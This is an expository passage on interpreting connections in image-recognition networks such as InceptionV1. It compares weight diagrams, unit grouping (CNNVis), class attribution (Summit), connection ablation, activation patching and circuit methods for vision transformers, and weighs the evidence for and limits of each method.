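Expanded weights can also reveal a pattern that the individual weights obscure. Unit 208 in the layer mixed3b responds to an area without colour in the middle of its receptive field. Its strongest inputs are several units that distinguish black and white from colour. The expanded weights to the layer before those units show that their combined effect is to detect the absence of colour in the centre.

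However, ignoring the ReLU can make a strong connection disappear. Some units in InceptionV1 detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. Suppose such a unit has two inputs with weights of 1. One detects fine texture on the left, so fine texture there excites it with a weight of 1. The other detects fine texture on the right, so fine texture on the left inhibits it with a weight of −1. The expanded weight from fine texture on the left to the boundary unit is

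1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0.

If the texture's activation is 5, the left detector's activation is also 5. The right detector's value is −5, but the ReLU changes it to 0. The boundary unit's activation is therefore 5, although the expanded weight is zero. *Visualizing Weights* describes this problem for unit 345 in mixed3b and suggests instead using the gradient on a particular image or the largest gradient that any input can produce.

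### How new was this, and how complete?

*Visualizing Weights* states that, as far as its authors know, the circuits project was the first to map the weights between hidden layers to meaningful algorithms. DrawNet had displayed such weights about five years earlier, but the analyses of the car and curve units also explain how the weights' positions and signs produce the upper unit's response, which DrawNet did not do.

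The two approaches are also more similar than they seem, because the Distill articles show each grid in full but usually only for the inputs with the largest weights. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* lets readers click on any unit and see its weights to the 50 most strongly connected units in the previous layer and in the next. Readers can use these to check whether the examples in the text are typical, but they can't see the remaining weights. *Visualizing Weights* acknowledges a long tail of small weights and says that nobody knows how much they matter.

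Polysemantic units make the tail harder to dismiss. If two connected units have five meanings each, the connection between them could represent any of 25 combinations. For example, the network has no dedicated car detector in the layer after mixed4c, and instead spreads the information from the car unit over several units that mostly detect dogs. *Zoom In* calls this *superposition* and suggests that it saves units, since cars and dogs rarely appear together. Someone who followed the strongest lines from the car unit would arrive at pictures of dogs and could easily think the diagram was wrong.

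The typical error of reading weights is therefore to mistake a plausible story about the largest ones for the whole computation.

### Grouping units to see the whole network

CNNVis, the tool from *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, draws lines between groups of units. To find the groups, it calculates each unit's average activation for every class in the training data. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, this gives each unit a list of ten numbers. A standard clustering algorithm then groups units with similar lists. Users can move a unit to another group if they disagree with the result.

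CNNVis measures the strength of a line between two groups with two averages, one of the positive weights and one of the negative weights. A single average could be misleading because positive and negative weights can cancel out. For example, four weights of 0.6, 0.4, −0.5 and −0.5 average to zero, but CNNVis records 0.5 and −0.5 and draws a green curve and a red one.

It then bundles lines of similar strength. It takes the strongest remaining connection and collects the lines whose strength is within a chosen distance of that connection's strength. Among these lines, it looks for sets in which every lower group connects to every upper group, and draws each set as one bundle. It repeats this until the remaining lines are too weak to display.

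Six deep learning researchers helped design CNNVis and tried it on a network with ten convolutional layers, which had an error of 11.3% on CIFAR-10. A version with 20 convolutional layers did worse, at 14.8%. In the CNNVis diagram, nearly all the weights in several consecutive layers of the deeper network were positive. The inputs to these layers had passed through ReLUs and so were never negative, which made the weighted sums mostly positive. A ReLU leaves positive values unchanged, so these layers acted almost like a single linear layer and added little.

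CNNVis also helped one of the researchers explain a failed training run, in which nearly all the weights had become negative. The units' sums were then mostly below zero, and their activations were zero on every class. A unit with zero output passes no gradient back to its weights, so training stalled. He added batch normalisation before each ReLU, and the new network reached an error of 9.4%.

In both cases, the useful observation was about the signs of thousands of weights, and it would have been easy to miss in diagrams of single units. The evidence that the tool is useful is still limited, because three of the six researchers were also co-authors of the paper. They tried the tool on their own problems, and there was no comparison group using ordinary debugging software.

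The typical error in grouping is to treat units as interchangeable because they respond to the same classes. For example, a wheel unit and a windscreen unit are both active on cars and trucks and inactive on birds, so they could easily end up in one group. The line from this group to a group of car units would not show that the windows sit above the wheels.

Averaging can also hide the strongest connection in a layer. Suppose 100 weights connect two groups of ten units. If one weight is 0.9 and the rest are 0.01, the average is 0.019. Two other groups whose weights are all 0.05 would get a thicker line.

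*Visualizing Weights* describes a different kind of grouping, which looks for a few patterns that many units' weights share. For six units that detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture, two patterns account for much of the weights. One combines lower-layer units that respond to fine texture, and the other combines those that respond to coarse texture. This grouping preserves more of the computation than a class average does, but a pattern can be polysemantic, and the ReLU acts on individual units rather than on patterns.

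### Attribution over a class of images

We have to run images through the network to find out which connections it uses for a particular class. *Summit* (2019) describes an interactive tool that does this for all 1,000 ImageNet classes in InceptionV1.

To calculate how much unit i contributes to unit j, Summit takes the part of the convolution that involves only these two units:

m_ji(p) = Σ_d w_ji(d) · a_i(p + d).

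This is a map with one value for every position p, and Summit keeps its maximum. For each image and each unit j, Summit marks the five units in the layer below with the highest maxima. The thickness of a line from i to j shows how many images in the class had i among the five marked for j.

Counting images prevents a few extreme activations from dominating the diagram, but it discards the size of each contribution. If the five largest contributions to a unit are always 50, 4, 3, 2 and 1, all five lines have the same thickness. A sixth unit that always contributes 0.99 gets no line.

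Summit also selects the most active units for each class, using each unit's maximum activation on an image. It then uses *PageRank*, an algorithm designed to rank web pages, to combine these units with the lines. A unit's score depends on how active it is and on its connections to other high-scoring units. The diagram shows the highest-scoring units in each layer.

In the diagram for the tench, a yellow-brown fish, the early layers contain no units for fish or water but many for fingers, hands and people. Units for fish bodies and scales first appear in mixed4d. Most of the training photographs of tench turned out to show a person holding the fish. For comparison, the researchers looked at the lionfish, which people avoid holding because of its venomous spines. Its diagram has no units for people.

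The paper concludes that the network uses people detectors to represent the tench. The comparison with the lionfish makes a coincidence unlikely, but it doesn't show that people raise the score for "tench". Any unit that detects people would be active on these photographs, whether or not the output depended on it. Summit's calculation ends at the last mixed layer and doesn't include the weights to the class scores, so a unit in the diagram could lower the score. Covering the people in the photographs or switching off the units would show whether they raise it.

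Units that are highly active on nearly every image cause a related problem, because they seem important for many classes. The researchers found five, including unit 67 in mixed3a, which responds to the frame of the image. They excluded these units and recalculated all the diagrams. A slightly more selective unit, such as one that responds to any bright background, might still be included. Subtracting each line's average over all classes would be more systematic.

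Taking the maximum also hides inhibition. If all the weights from unit i to unit j are negative, i's contribution can't exceed zero, so it ranks below every unit with a positive contribution. In the dog-head circuit, Summit would tend to show the units that excite a left-facing detector and omit the right-facing ones that suppress it.

Rajaram and colleagues multiply activation by a gradient instead. Their score for units m and n in neighbouring layers is

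|a_m| · ∂‖a_n‖/∂a_m,

where ‖a_n‖ measures the overall size of unit n's feature map. They average the score over the chosen images. The gradient takes into account whether unit n is active, which Summit's contribution does not. In the three-unit example with hidden windows, Summit's calculation would give the wheel unit a contribution of 1, whereas the gradient score would be zero.

One algorithm builds a circuit by first picking a fixed number of units in the lowest layer, then choosing the units in each higher layer that have the largest total score with those already selected. It goes back and forth through the layers until the selection stops changing. Units that suppress the rest of the circuit have negative scores, so this method tends to leave them out.

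They tested the algorithm on 100 photographs of taxis, minivans, pickups and sports cars, selecting five units per layer. It found the car unit in mixed4c and the window, body and wheel units in mixed4b. Since mixed4b has 512 units, five chosen at random would almost never include all three. Weights and attribution therefore agree for this circuit. In all three layers it covered, the algorithm also selected other car units that the original analysis of the largest weights had not included.

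### Switching off a connection

An attribution is a prediction about what would happen if the lower unit changed, and we can check it by changing that unit. Ordinary ablation tests the whole unit, because it affects everything that takes input from it. To test a single connection, we need to block only the lower unit's effect on the higher unit through that connection.

Rajaram and colleagues do this by switching off the circuit's units in one layer and recalculating the next layer. They then restore every unit in that layer outside the circuit to its original activation. In the three-unit example, we would switch off the wheel unit, let the car unit respond, and keep all other units that use the wheel signal at their original activations. Any change in the output must then have passed from the wheel unit through the car unit.

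They needed to know in advance which intermediate concepts a network should have, so they made a dataset called CatFish. Each image places pictures from two ImageNet classes, such as a tabby cat and a pair of pyjamas, on a neutral background, and the correct answer is the combination. CatFish has 20 combinations of ten classes. They fine-tuned a version of InceptionV1 on these images and could expect it to detect the two parts separately.

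For each part, they used 25 images to select a circuit in the last three layers. They compared their method, which chooses units by attribution, with three simpler ones that choose units at random, by activation size or by weight size. Blocking the units chosen at random or by weight hardly affected accuracy. Blocking the most active units clearly affected it, and blocking those chosen by attribution affected it much more.

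The result for weights may not be comparable to the successful analysis of the car unit, though the two seem to conflict. That analysis started from a unit already known to detect cars and followed its largest weights down. If we choose units for tabby cats by the size of their weights without starting from a tabby unit, nothing connects the choice to cats. The experiment is therefore good evidence that large weights alone don't identify the units behind a concept, but weaker evidence against following the weights from a known unit.

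When the researchers blocked the sports-car circuit and showed the network a sports car with a loafer, it gave roughly equal probability to every combination that included a loafer. It had lost the information about the car but kept the information about the shoe. This is the most convincing result, because general damage to the network would probably have affected both.

They then used the method to protect CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Words in a picture can mislead CLIP, so it may mislabel a photograph of a red traffic light that contains the words "green traffic light". They used 50 images to find the units that respond to text, then removed the circuit. This affected 6% of the connections in one layer and raised accuracy on misleading images from 3% to 87%. They tried three layers and several circuit sizes, so if 87% was the best result, it probably slightly overstates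 how well the method would work on new images.

### What intervention can miss

Redundant units can hide one another's effects. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) raises another problem for diagrams with several layers, which is that researchers often require every unit in a circuit to affect the output when they ablate it, even units with no direct connection to the output.

This rule can remove real connections. Suppose unit A has an activation of 4 and excites units B and D, each with a weight of 1. Unit C has a bias of 5, a weight of 1 from B and a weight of −1 from D:

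- With all units active, C is 4 − 4 + 5 = 5.
- Without B, C is 0 − 4 + 5 = 1.
- Without A, both B and D are silent, and C is 0 − 0 + 5 = 5.

B depends on A, and C depends on B, but ablating A leaves C unchanged, so under the usual rule A would not belong to the circuit that produces C. The more selective test is to ablate A but restore D to 4. B then becomes silent and C drops to 1, which reveals the connection.

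We can't always join two tested connections into a path. Even if the arrows from A to B and from B to C are both correct, A may have no overall effect on C because another path cancels the effect through B.

The replacement value also affects the result. If a unit's activation is rarely zero, ablating the unit by setting it to zero puts the network into a state that no photograph would produce. A common alternative is *activation patching*, which replaces a unit's activation with the one it has on a different image. This keeps each value realistic, but the result depends on the second image. For example, if the first image shows a car on a road, patching from an image of an empty road removes the car, while patching from an image of a beach also removes the road, so units for tarmac may appear to belong to the car circuit.

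### The picture at each node

Whatever the lines mean, a reader interprets them through the pictures that they join. The systems use different ones:

| System | Meaning of a line | Picture at a node |
|---|---|---|
| DrawNet | a large weight | four top images |
| Distill articles | weights with their positions and signs | usually a synthesised image |
| CNNVis | average weights between groups | the top image patch for each unit, with four more available |
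| *Summit* | the number of images for which a unit is among the top five contributors | a synthesised image, with ten top patches available |
| Rajaram and colleagues | activation times gradient | top images |

The nodes in the Visual Concept Connectome, which Kowal and colleagues presented in 2024, are groups of image regions rather than units. The regions in a group produce similar activations in a layer, and the method uses derivatives to estimate how much each group contributes to groups in later layers. Its pictures are cut-outs of the regions that define a node, whereas the pictures in the other systems are examples of what activates a unit.

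*From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) defines both top images and synthesised images as those that make a unit's activation as large as possible. We get a photograph if we search a dataset, and a synthesised image if we search all possible images, usually by changing the pixels step by step. The synthesised image can isolate what drives the unit, while a photograph also contains things that happen to accompany it.

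In experiments with people, photographs were more informative than synthesised images. Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed participants either photographs or synthesised images that strongly activated a unit of InceptionV1, then asked which of two new photographs also strongly activated it. Participants were right 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with synthesised images, where guessing would give 50%. They were also faster and more confident with photographs.

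Participants still did better with photographs when they saw only one example, with 73% correct compared with 65% for synthesised images. The drop from 92% to 73% suggests that the number of images at a node matters more than their type. So DrawNet's four photographs per unit seem a reasonable choice, though the experiment did not test DrawNet.

The test may favour photographs somewhat because the images participants judged were also photographs. A person can match a dog to another dog without knowing whether the unit responds to the fur or to the snout. A synthesised image might be more useful for a question such as "Would this unit respond to fur without a dog?"

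Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses for 767 units. Photographs were again more helpful. None of the newer networks had units easier to predict than those of InceptionV1, even though some were far larger or had been trained on far more images. Pictures that work well for the car unit in *Zoom In* may therefore not work as well for units in recent models.

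Synthesised images can also misrepresent what a unit does. Geirhos and colleagues (2023) built networks whose synthesised images were arbitrary pictures, unrelated to the units' responses to photographs. This is possible because the search for an image passes through inputs that look nothing like photographs, and a network can process such inputs differently. The researchers also found evidence of a similar difference in ordinary networks, where synthesised images and photographs of the same class activated the layers quite differently.

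*From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* shows, on AlexNet and ResNet-50, that someone with access to a network's weights can manipulate both the pictures of its units and the circuits that researchers find in it. Deliberate manipulation is a concern mainly when we have to trust somebody else's model. But the result also means that a convincing diagram doesn't prove the network works as shown, even if every picture and line in it was calculated correctly.

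### Circuits in recent vision models

Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025), in *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, developed a method to extract the connections behind each output category in networks such as AlexNet. They treat the network as a model for studying how a visual system gets from the retina to categories. Cichy and colleagues used DrawNet for a similar purpose. The diagram starts from a category instead of a chosen unit, so it can leave out connections that are unnecessary for that category.

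In a vision transformer, connections are harder to define. Each component, such as an attention head, adds its output to a shared set of numbers called the *residual stream*, and every later component takes its input from there, so two components can interact even if they are many layers apart. A transformer with 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one further block, has over 11,000 pairs in which one component can affect the other.

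*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) treats these pairs as possible connections and uses activation patching to choose among them. Its method, Vi-CD, compares an image with an altered version that lacks the evidence for the object. The altered version is meant to keep the network's activations realistic, since setting activations to zero can produce unrealistic states. Vi-CD first simplifies the graph to reduce the number of connections to test, then looks for a set that is enough to reproduce the model's behaviour on the task.

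More than one set of connections may be sufficient. If the network can recognise a car by its wheels or by its windows, either the wheel connections or the window connections alone might reproduce the right answer. A diagram of only one set would be correct but incomplete, and would wrongly suggest that the network ignores the other part. *Seeing Through Circuits* also uses its circuits to steer the model, which tests whether the selected connections can change the output.

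Other work connects sparse-autoencoder features instead of units, since these features may separate the different meanings of a polysemantic unit. Marks and colleagues (2024) built such circuits in language models. But the autoencoder reconstructs the activations imperfectly, so some of the original computation may be missing from the circuit.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies a feature-based approach to models that process images and text. Experts manually combine features with similar functions into one node, and the strength of the line between two nodes is the sum of the attributions between their features. As in CNNVis, the grouping makes a large diagram legible. If attributions can be negative, though, they can cancel in the sum, as 3 and −3 would. CNNVis avoided this problem by keeping two averages.

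One of its diagrams starts from a picture of Mars and leads to features for a space shuttle, although the picture contains no shuttle. In another experiment, the researchers suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated features for Earth that they had found in a separate circuit. The features in later layers and the model's answer then changed to concepts related to Earth.

This is direct evidence that the selected features affect the answer. It is weaker evidence for the individual lines, because replacing all the Mars features at once would probably change the answer even if some of the lines were wrong. To test a line, we would have to block the route between two nodes and leave the rest unchanged, as Rajaram and colleagues did.

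We also don't know whether a circuit would look the same if we found it with different images. Rajaram and colleagues used 100 photographs for cars and 25 for each CatFish concept. If another 100 car photographs produced a different selection of units, the first circuit would partly reflect which photographs were chosen. *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses this kind of concern by seeking mathematical guarantees that a circuit is stable. Without such guarantees, researchers could still split their images in half, find a circuit with each half and report how many units and connections the two share.
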